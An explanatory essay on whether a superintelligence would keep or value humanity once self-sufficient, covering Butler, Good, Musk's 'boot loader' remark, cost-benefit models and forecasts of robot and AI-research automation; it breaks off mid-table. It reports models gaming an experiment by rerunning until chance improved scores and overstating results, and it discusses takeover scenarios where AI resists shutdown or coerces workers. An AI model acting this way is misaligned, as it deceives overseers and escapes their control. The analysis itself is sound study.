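# Would a superintelligence still need or value the people who made it?

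## What is the claim that people are needed only to create a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a population of AI systems, far more capable than people at nearly every task. People would have to create the first one. They would design it, or build the machines that designed it, and make its chips, run its power stations and fix what broke. Some writers argue that once the system could keep itself going, it would no longer depend on people, who would have nothing left to offer it, and it would have no reason to keep them unless it cared about them for their own sake. Others reply that human work or knowledge would still have some value, or that a superintelligence might look after people even if they were of no use to it. Nobody has a superintelligence to examine, so the dispute is mostly about incentives, costs and values.

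Samuel Butler published a version of this claim in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. The best-known modern version is from 2014, when Elon Musk publicly hoped that humanity was more than a "boot loader" for a digital superintelligence. Modern versions rely on a few concepts from the study of AI risk.

### Aims, means and ends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to establish the term "superintelligence", especially in his 2014 book of that name. Burden (2023) points out in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that Bostrom's definition leaves open how someone might build a superintelligence. The definition also leaves open what goals the system would have. Researchers call an AI system aligned when it behaves according to the values of some person, institution or larger group. A misaligned system has aims that seriously conflict with what its developers intended. A takeover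 would occur if misaligned systems gained effectively all power against people's will.

A system can be misaligned without being malicious. Bostrom's best-known example is a system with the trivial aim of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it could make more by turning the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory. It also has reason to stop its overseers from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips.

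Something has instrumental value when it is a means to a further end, and it keeps that value only while it serves that end. A train ticket, for example, is worth having only until the journey is over. Something has final value to an agent that values it for its own sake, as most parents value their children. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between the final goals an AI system ultimately tries to achieve and the instrumental goals it adopts along the way. To an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips, a human engineer has only instrumental value, and only until a machine can do the engineer's job.

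Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, a system at any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and it is hard to see why more of that skill would make a system built to make paperclips care about people. Not everyone accepts this. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 interview in which Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Mitchell could be right about the systems people will build even if the thesis is true, because the thesis concerns which minds are possible. *The Silicon Man*, Arena's essay on Musk's remark, notes that current AI systems learn from trillions of fragments of human text and gives that as a reason to doubt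 that their successors would be wholly alien. Even so, learning from human text may not give a system human values.

Instrumental convergence is the companion idea that most goals, however different, make the same few things useful. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro's examples include self-preservation, resources, self-improvement and resistance to any change of goal. A system designed to make paperclips, for instance, will make more of them if it keeps running and has more energy and computers. People are an obstacle because they use land and fuel that the system could put to other uses, and because they might try to switch it off.

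Omohundro and Bostrom reason about an idealised agent that always chooses whatever action best serves its goal. Burden cautions that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave this way, and that nobody can yet say whether a superintelligence would. A system with muddled motives might spare or harm people without considering their value to it. Arguments about usefulness assume that a superintelligence would consider this value, which makes them easy to state and check but less certain as predictions.

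### From Butler's machines to Musk's boot loader

Butler was a young English sheep farmer when he sent *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, which printed it on 13 June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was less than four years old, and Butler, half in jest, extended its theory to machines. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays for animals and plants, and he said that people were creating their own successors.

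Butler expected the machines that succeeded humanity to treat people kindly. People would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better in captivity than they did in the wild. He expected this because machines would need people to feed them, repair them, scrap the dead ones for parts and, above all, help make new ones. If humanity died out, he wrote, the machines would be as badly off as the British would be if every animal in Great Britain died and no ship could reach the island. But he thought machines would depend wholly on people for the survival of their kind only until they could reproduce on their own. He thought that day was very remote, though he noted that machines already helped to make machines and that people's own interests favored this development.

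The hopeful forecast and the modern worry both assume that good treatment depends on need. Butler expected machines to treat people well because they would need them, so his argument gives no reason to expect good treatment once the need ends. His comparison with livestock offers little reassurance even while the need lasts. Butler included cattle and sheep among the animals that people treat kindly, and maintained that meat-eating had made the lower animals happier on the whole. Sheep continue to exist because they are useful, but on terms that suit the farmer. Butler ends the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, which suggests that he did not put much trust in their kindness.

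Butler reused the letter's material in *Erewhon* (1872), his satirical novel about a country that has given up its machines. He recalled in a later preface that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. A treatise in the novel answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs bumblebees to set seed. People do for machines what the bees do for clover. By the same analogy, machines that could reproduce on their own would no longer need people for this.

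A century later, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines designing machines rather than reproducing. In a 1965 paper he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpassed anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was describing what people would need to invent, and didn't directly address what the machine would need from people. But it follows that a machine better than people at designing its successors would not need human designers.

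In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) had already said that people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters, and he said the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. People are equally useless in both outcomes, and which one occurs depends on the machines' aims.

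Musk made his version of the claim on 3 August 2014, the same day he recommended Bostrom's book and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) quotes his post, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." Musk added that this was increasingly probable. On 2 April 2025 he no longer expressed that hope, writing that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence".

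A boot loader is a small program that runs when someone switches on a computer. It prepares the machine and loads the operating system, the main program that runs everything else. Its work is then done and it stops running, but as Arena notes, the computer does not necessarily delete it.

The boot loader metaphor is less bleak than it sounds. Computers keep their boot loaders for years, because a boot loader takes up almost no room and the machine needs it at every start. Musk has offered a similar reason for keeping people. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* quotes him as saying in 2024 that biological intelligence would fall below 1 per cent of all intelligence but "can serve as a backstop", since silicon circuit boards do badly when exposed to the elements. This gives a superintelligence a reason to keep some people, but a weak one, because a backstop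 does not require eight billion people and the system could look for sturdier hardware instead.

Musk has also come to speak of the boot loader's role with less regret. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he said humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, while still warning about AI's dangers. Google co-founder Larry Page had gone further years earlier, when, as the physicist Max Tegmark recalls, he argued with Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The view that it would be good for machines to succeed people is a judgment about values, and it doesn't establish what a superintelligence would do with the people still alive.

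The opposite view, that a superintelligence would always need people, has had surprisingly few defenders in print. In 2012 the researcher Kaj Sotala was surveying proposals for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI. One of his headings, "They Will Need Us", covered claims that AI is no great danger because it will always need something that people have. He had two sources for such claims, Butler and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, and asked readers online for more. Lucas had argued from Gödel's theorem in logic that people can see the truth of certain mathematical statements that no machine can prove. One reader objected that even if Lucas were right, he would have shown only that machines differ from people, not that machines need people.

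Sotala wanted arguments that destroying humanity would lose something irreplaceable. He set aside the economic argument that machines would gain more by trading with people than by destroying them, because writers had already defended it at length. One reader reported an interview in which the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge said that old dependencies are very hard to remove from a complex system, and that people would make a good backup because they would eventually build a superintelligence again if all the machines vanished. Another suggested that superintelligences would study their own origins to understand what aliens they might meet. Someone else replied that detailed scans and blueprints of humanity might take little space to store, so a system could keep those without keeping the people. The thin response shows that people had done very little careful work on a claim they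 often make in conversation, though there may still be a good case for it.

### The argument in steps

Neither Butler, Good nor Musk set the reasoning out in full. A version with its premises showing would run like this:

1. Only people can bring a superintelligence into being.
2. Once the system can sustain itself, machines can do everything that people do for it, and do it better.
3. The system values people only as means to its own ends.
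4. Keeping people costs the system something.
5. So, once it can sustain itself, the system will not keep people.

The conclusion does not depend on the premise about creation. Without it, the argument is equally strong or weak for people and for any other creatures the system happened to find on the planet. The premise still matters, because it makes the conclusion feel like ingratitude and explains why there is a period of dependence, when powerful AI systems exist but cannot yet keep going without human labour. Any bargaining power that people have falls within that period.

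The premise about replacement is that machines will be better than people after a certain point. That point is the arrival of what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that, with their chips, power and robots, could survive and multiply if every person died. Being better is not quite enough for the argument, because a worker who is worse than a machine at every task may still be worth employing if the machine's time is scarce and the worker's wages are low, although there was little work for horses once engines were plentiful. The argument needs the stronger claim that what people could add would be worth nothing to the system, or at least less than the resources needed to support them.

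The claim depends mostly on the premise that the system values people only as means. A misaligned system would not necessarily meet this premise, because its aims could go seriously against its developers' intentions and still include some regard for human beings, perhaps a small or distorted one. A well-aligned system would not meet it at all, which is why Good wanted machines to have the aim of serving people.

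If people are worth exactly nothing to the system, even a tiny burden from keeping them is enough for it to decide against them. Arena illustrates how this could happen without hatred by pointing to builders who are merely indifferent to ants and destroy their colonies to put up houses. The argument is fragile because it relies on people having no value at all to the system. If the burden is small, even a little value could reverse the conclusion.

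The usual argument for extinction by misaligned AI does not depend on whether people are useful to the system. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, developers fail to specify what they want, and the system adopts self-preservation and the acquisition of resources as instrumental goals. It improves itself until it far outstrips people, and when they try to correct it or switch it off, it resists and wins. This argument supplies a motive for harming people. Under the boot loader argument, even a system with that motive has a reason to hold back, but only while it still needs human engineers and miners.

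### Why past service drops out

The fact that people built a superintelligence gives it no instrumental reason to keep them. Let B be everything the system has gained from people so far, including its own existence. Suppose that keeping people from now on would bring it further benefits G and losses C. It then has B + G − C if it keeps them and B if it does not, since harming people later would not undo its creation. The difference is G − C, so the past benefit does not affect the instrumental case for keeping them, however large it is.

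Past service can still matter indirectly. A good record may be evidence that people will be useful again. Other parties may watch how the system treats its makers and deal with it accordingly. Or the system may care about its makers as such, which would be something like gratitude and would count as a final value. In each case, the past affects the decision by changing G, the benefit still to come as the system judges it. Someone who appeals to past service has to say which of these ways they mean.

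### When would it keep people?

A system that doesn't need people might still keep them, as many households keep a cat that has never caught a mouse. Musk's estimates imply that people will probably lose control of AI but survive. IBTimes UK's *'No Way to Stop It'* (2026) reports that he told The Economist people would "almost certainly" no longer control AI by 2036, and that he put the risk of human extinction from it at between 10 and 20 per cent.

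Splitting G into its parts gives a test. A system that weighs costs and benefits will keep people if

U + F + T > C

where U is their usefulness to it, F is the final value it places on them, and T is what it would gain from third parties by keeping them, or lose by not keeping them. Another AI system, for instance, might pay for people's survival or retaliate for their deaths. C is the cost of keeping them. It includes the opportunity cost of the land, energy and materials they use, meaning what those resources would have yielded in their best other use. It also includes the threat that people pose, since they might sabotage the system, try to shut it down or build a rival to it. If getting rid of people would itself be expensive, because they would fight or because machinery would be lost in the fighting, that expense comes off C.

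The boot loader argument is the special case in which U, F and T are zero and C is positive. An objector has to show that the left-hand side is larger than the argument assumes, or that the right-hand side is smaller.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the land and energy people use would otherwise yield the system 70 units of output a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 3 per cent chance that people do it damage worth 1,000 units, an expected loss of 30. C is then 70 + 30, or 100. People do work worth 10 units, the system places no final value on them, and no third party takes an interest. Because 10 is less than 100, the system does not keep them, even though they are of some use.

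A different system has robots that do all the work, so U is zero. People cannot hurt it, which lowers C to 70. It places a final value of 50 on people's survival, and another AI system will pay it 25 a year to leave them alone. The total of 75 is more than 70, so it keeps them. These people survive and the first group does not, even though the first group is more useful. If the final value were 40 instead of 50, the total would be 65 and these people would not survive either.

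The test compares keeping everyone with keeping no one, but a superintelligence could also keep some people. In the second case, keeping everyone leaves the system 5 units better off. Suppose it could instead keep a tenth of the population for a tenth of the cost, 7 units. Suppose also that it cares mainly that humanity continues, so even the smaller population is worth 30 units to it. It would then be 23 units better off without any payment from outside, and it would keep only a tenth of the population.

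## When could AI systems keep themselves going without people?

The boot loader argument applies only once AI is self-sufficient, meaning it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely with nobody left alive. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models' abilities and risks, proposed this test in January 2026.

Cotra wanted a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence", a term so loose that some people already apply it to existing models. The choice of definition can change forecasts by decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics' median forecast was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

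### What would the machines have to do?

AI systems run on chips, which need electricity. With nobody alive, robots would have to run the power stations, repair the power lines, maintain the data centers and replace whatever wore out, just to keep the existing systems going.

The systems could first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Cotra expects those gains to run out eventually, after which further growth would require more chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits onto them with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. They would also have to build new power plants and buildings to house the chips. Over longer periods, the systems would need substitutes for scarce materials and protection from geomagnetic storms and from the heat and pollution of their own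 industry. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science far beyond what people know.

The robots would also have to build more robots, which they could sustain only if each one lasted long enough. In a made-up example, a robot that lasts 50 weeks and spends two-fifths of its time on mines, power stations and chip plants has 30 weeks left. If building its replacement takes 10 weeks of robot labour, it has 20 weeks to spare and the population can grow. If each robot lasted only 15 weeks, it would have 9 weeks left for the 10-week job, and the population would shrink however capable the systems directing it were.

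Chips are probably the hardest part of the supply chain to run without people. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has summarised a proposal for a self-sustaining robot industry on the Moon, which would take six generations of machinery and a few decades. The first generation would make gases, water, crude alloys and solar cells, and only the sixth would make all its own electronics. AI systems on Earth would have a large head start, because they would inherit working mines and factories.

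A model could have every skill on this list and still not be self-sufficient. Cotra imagines a world where AI systems could build and maintain power plants by operating robots, but people still do the work. If everyone died, the systems might not get enough robots into place before the grid failed. Self-sufficiency therefore depends on what companies have installed as well as what the best model can do. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip plants and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist.

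Misaligned systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But they could take over before that point and keep people working, and Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before putting controls in place. She also expects a confusing period in which people still do odd tasks along the chain and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace.

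### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the replacement of people in any sector into three stages. Farming has not reached even the first. She estimates that yields would fall by well over 90 per cent without tractors and other machines. They would fall by 100 per cent without people, because the machines would sit idle in the fields. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines make each other more productive.

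A sector reaches adequacy when machines working alone can produce something, however little. It reaches parity when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy. A computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner, and the partner can avoid weakening the computer's play only by accepting its every move.

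The boot loader argument assumes that machines can do everything people do for the system, and do it better. Cotra's stages separate these two conditions, which could be met years apart. At some point after adequacy, a system could survive without people, but it would still produce more with them until supremacy. Between those points, people would still be useful but could no longer stop the system by withholding their work. How much that work would be worth is a separate question.

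AI systems that could make their own chips would still not quite be self-sufficient if they couldn't replace chips as fast as they failed. Suppose an AI population runs on a million chips, a fifth of which fail each year. If the machines alone could make only 50,000 chips a year, the stock would fall towards 250,000, where yearly failures equal yearly output. It would fall further if chip output dropped as the AI population shrank.

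Cotra expects two sectors, AI research and AI production, to set the pace for the rest. AI production covers everything that goes into making and running AI systems, from power plants to chip factories. In 2026 she thought research was very close to adequacy and would not have been totally shocked to learn that it was already there. Her best guess, though, was that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, would get stuck within weeks if left to themselves. Adequacy would be easy to miss, since no company would hand its research over to machines that could only just manage it.

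She expects research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data than today's to learn new skills, such as operating robots, running mines and making chips. Reaching the same three stages in production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machinery for it to control. If research automation stalled, the production stages would therefore come much later.

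### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI could keep itself going without people. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and she wrote in January that it might come within five. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

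Lee's main reason is his experience with earlier robots. Six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin margins slowed their spread. Waymo's driverless cars also work, but he expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless.

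Cotra agrees that humanoid robots are not very useful yet. She thinks the main reason is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If she is right, better models could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate, in which case engineers will have to improve hands, motors and batteries too, and hardware usually takes longer to improve than software.

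### Hands and brains

Lee calls the human hand miraculous because it has a great many touch sensors, moves precisely in many directions and can pick up an object without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so robots cannot learn from such data. Others reply that robots may not need to copy human touch, just as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

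Recent results support that reply, at least for some tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of difficult robot tasks says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but the company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both by sight alone. However, its method starts with a person steering the robot through each task hundreds of times, which would be a slow way to cover all the work in a mine or a chip plant.

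Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, which the company announced on 10 November 2026, has done useful factory work. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot in which the model controlled Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets out of bins and put them on trays in the order each vehicle needed, with 96 per cent success. This is good evidence that a humanoid can do one repetitive job outside a laboratory, but little evidence that it could do the range of jobs self-sufficiency needs. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, told reporters that developers have to choose between top accuracy at particular tasks and competence at many. Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director quoted in UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, expects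 the last 4 per cent to be difficult.

Those few per cent matter because physical jobs involve a series of steps. If a job had twenty steps, each with a 96 per cent chance of success, and nobody corrected mistakes, the robot would finish it only 44 per cent of the time. The Apollo robot did fix some gaps in its trays by itself, and longer jobs would need that ability.

Finer work is harder for robots. DeepMind tested the new model on more than 200 laboratory tasks and found success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than its predecessor's, depending on the task, but the predecessor's rates were often low. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the earlier model's results with a dexterous hand. It succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but in only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in and 44 per cent of attempts to tie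 a rubbish bag. Even if the new model doubled the rate for screwing in a bulb, it would fail more than a quarter of the time.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them write code to operate a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed a total of five dishes. When they succeeded in moving a box to a shelf, they always did it by pressing the box between the robot's palms. A separate program kept the robot balanced throughout, so the test measured planning and handling rather than control of a whole body. In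 Anthropic's own experiments, models also could not control humanoids without a pretrained controller.

Grasping was the weak point in these results, but another experiment suggests that some of the trouble lies in how engineers connect the model to the machine. The results may therefore support Lee less than they first seem to. The research group Robocurve had Astra use real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. The researchers then kept the same model and arms but let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once. It succeeded in all 10 attempts, and the median time fell to 4 minutes.

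Whole jobs remain much harder than single movements. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes Robots' Last Exam, a test released on 28 November 2026 that sets whole jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses and laboratories. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 46 of 80 isolated steps, and 5 of 16 whole jobs when it could move a pair of grippers freely through the air. None of the nine models completed a whole job when they had to work through a realistic robot body. The drop from 5 jobs to none with a realistic body fits Lee's view, while the 11 failures with free-moving grippers fit Cotra's.

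Robots trained specifically for physical work do better on new tasks, though they are still unreliable. The Chinese company X Square Robot tested its latest model on real robots with 312 tasks it had not been prepared for, and it succeeded at 55.1 per cent of them, according to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026). A self-sufficient population would constantly meet unfamiliar tasks, so this result is more relevant than a high score on a job the robot has practised.

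### How many robots, and how long would they last?

Lee estimates that it would take ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. He accepts that manufacturing becomes quite predictable once production is growing rapidly, because costs fall by a steady percentage each time output doubles. He and Cotra disagree about whether the robots now on sale are good enough for that trend to have started.

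The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimated that manufacturers shipped 19,100 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, up 272 per cent on a year earlier, and would ship nearly 60,000 over the whole year (Hindustan Times, *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder*, 2026). If output doubled every year from 60,000, manufacturers would have built about 3.8 million humanoids by the end of 2031 and 123 million by the end of 2036. Cotra says an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robot bodies, which five years of doubling might be enough to produce. Meeting Lee's requirement would take at least ten years of doubling.

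Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives reasons for caution about extending such a trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Smart Analytics Global counts more than 70 per cent of the market as industrial and commercial, but a commercial buyer may still be experimenting. Robot makers told AFP in 2026 that the humanoids at Hyundai and BMW sites were there on trial, and that most humanoids either followed narrow routines or had a person steering them, according to The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*. But Epoch AI also points out that producers have barely begun to automate their own assembly lines, which leaves room for growth to continue.

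This arithmetic may not hold if robots wear out quickly. If manufacturers built 61 million robots in 2036 and each worked for only a week, just 1.2 million would be working at any one time. A human body, as Lee says, can work for decades in all sorts of conditions, and a cut finger heals. Robots fail in ways their makers don't foresee. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, some of Agility Robotics' older machines shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. Data on how long robots last and what they cost to repair would do most to settle this part of the dispute, but production figures and benchmark scores don't include them.

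Lee allows that quantity can make up for quality. Very cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after someone redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. So he would treat a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if they weren't especially good.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is what people know from practice but have never put into words. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind all the machines and textbooks, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants. Thousands of workers in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that one machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

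Cotra has two replies. Companies could train AI systems on that knowledge before anyone disappeared, because automating the work would be profitable. Or the systems might become so good at learning that they could start from textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Training would preserve what workers already do, and general learning ability would help with faults nobody had seen before.

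Automating a chip plant would not obviously be profitable. Lee doubts that a plant would run much faster without its workers, and the savings on wages would be modest. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more plants, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer they depend on, can supply. Lee agrees that more plants would be very profitable, but suspects that they are hard to build elsewhere mainly because Taiwanese expertise is difficult to pass on. If so, companies have a strong reason to capture the knowledge that he thinks machines would lack. The firms that make thousands of obscure components further back in the supply chain have less to gain from this, but Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill the gaps in automation there.

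Neither of them had figures for how automated chip plants already are. Lee guesses that machines do most of the routine work and people mainly fix things. A plant like that could have very few workers and still be far from adequacy, since it would stop at the first fault the machines couldn't repair. Robot counts can also overstate how well a factory could run without people. Epoch AI notes that most industrial robots in use follow scripts or have human operators, so a factory full of them may have very few that can handle unexpected problems.

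### How many people does AI need today?

Self-sufficiency is an all-or-nothing milestone, so Cotra also proposes counting how many people AI systems still need. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain, work out how many people could die without affecting the AI systems, and track how that number changes.

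If the true figure were 40 million, it would be half of 1 per cent of humanity. Most people are therefore already unnecessary to AI in this direct sense. Many more are needed indirectly, because technicians need food, medicine and roads, and somebody had to train them. Collier made a similar point when she said it was hard to separate chips and energy from the rest of the economy.

Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether an AI system needs a million workers or a thousand. A system that needs tens of millions depends on functioning societies and could be stopped by a general refusal to work, but one that needs only a few thousand could pay, persuade or threaten them individually. Humanity as a whole might therefore lose its bargaining power well before AI systems stopped needing any workers.

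She suggests that an AI population might get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people, who would need no expertise. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would not put up with it. But he thinks it would take far more people, probably tens of millions.

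His reason is that the leftover tasks are scattered. Robots might do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the other 1 per cent. Others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. If the world had 500,000 such sites and each needed one person on hand at all hours, each site would need 4.2 people working 40 hours a week to cover all 168 hours. That is 2.1 million people in total, even if each had almost nothing to do. The number would fall if a system could close the less important sites, or if robots could handle most of the emergencies.

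This also explains why Lee watches humanoids. Companies may find it cheaper to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. They would look highly automated but still depend on people. A humanoid that could replace any worker could take over the remaining work too. Cotra cares less about the type of machine, and would take any steady spread of automation along the chain as a sign that her forecast was on track.

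### Could better AI research shorten the wait?

AI systems may not have to rely on robots like today's to keep themselves going. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory work to design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines might not need most of today's industrial supply chain. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it might require a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop. Nobody has built such machines, so the forecast depends on how fast much more capable AI systems could do science. The closest available evidence is how much AI now contributes to AI research.

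AI already contributes a good deal to the development of new models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely more on METR's judgment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Cotra as concluding that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

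A doubling of Anthropic's pace is still some way from parity. If the earlier pace was 1, the present pace is 2. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the difference, Anthropic without it would be moving at about 1.2, a loss of 40 per cent. The actual loss would be greater, since the earlier pace already included some help from AI. At a loss of 40 per cent, parity would require AI systems working alone to maintain more than 60 per cent of the present pace. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly used the models as assistants and that the models had made few wholly independent contributions so far.

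OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents, working alone, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

Doing research from beginning to end is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, or 35 per cent on a generous reading that ignored how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until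 they got better scores by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that probably knew the paper from their training still did not match its method, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

That experiment covered a single discovery, but another had a similar result. Researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the papers' human authors rejected both attempts. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, never fundamentally changed their approach, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. This matters for chip plants too, because Cotra's second reply about tacit knowledge depends on AI systems being able to fail at an unfamiliar job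 and then try something different.

Both experiments suggest that research is well below parity, but neither shows that it is below adequacy, which requires only that machines working alone make some progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone for programming that resembles parity. It is reached when an AI company would rather lose its human engineers than its AI systems. One of the group's forecasters moved his median estimate for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

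The pace of progress is also disputed. Owen and Bye call it exceptionally fast, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities are getting harder to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that work inside OpenAI and Google is messier than benchmark tasks, and that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. Both views can be right, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months but still failed at more than half of them.

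## Would human work still be worth paying for?

An AI system that could survive without people might still gain by employing them. If it had more work than its machines could do, any job a person did would free a machine for something else. The economist David Ricardo made the classic version of this argument about trade between countries in 1817, and people now often apply it to AI.

### Hot dogs and buns

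A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to produce that good than its trading partner would. It can have this advantage even if it is worse at producing everything. Ricardo's law is that both parties can gain if each produces more of what it has a comparative advantage in and trades for the rest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, he imagines two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both.

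| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

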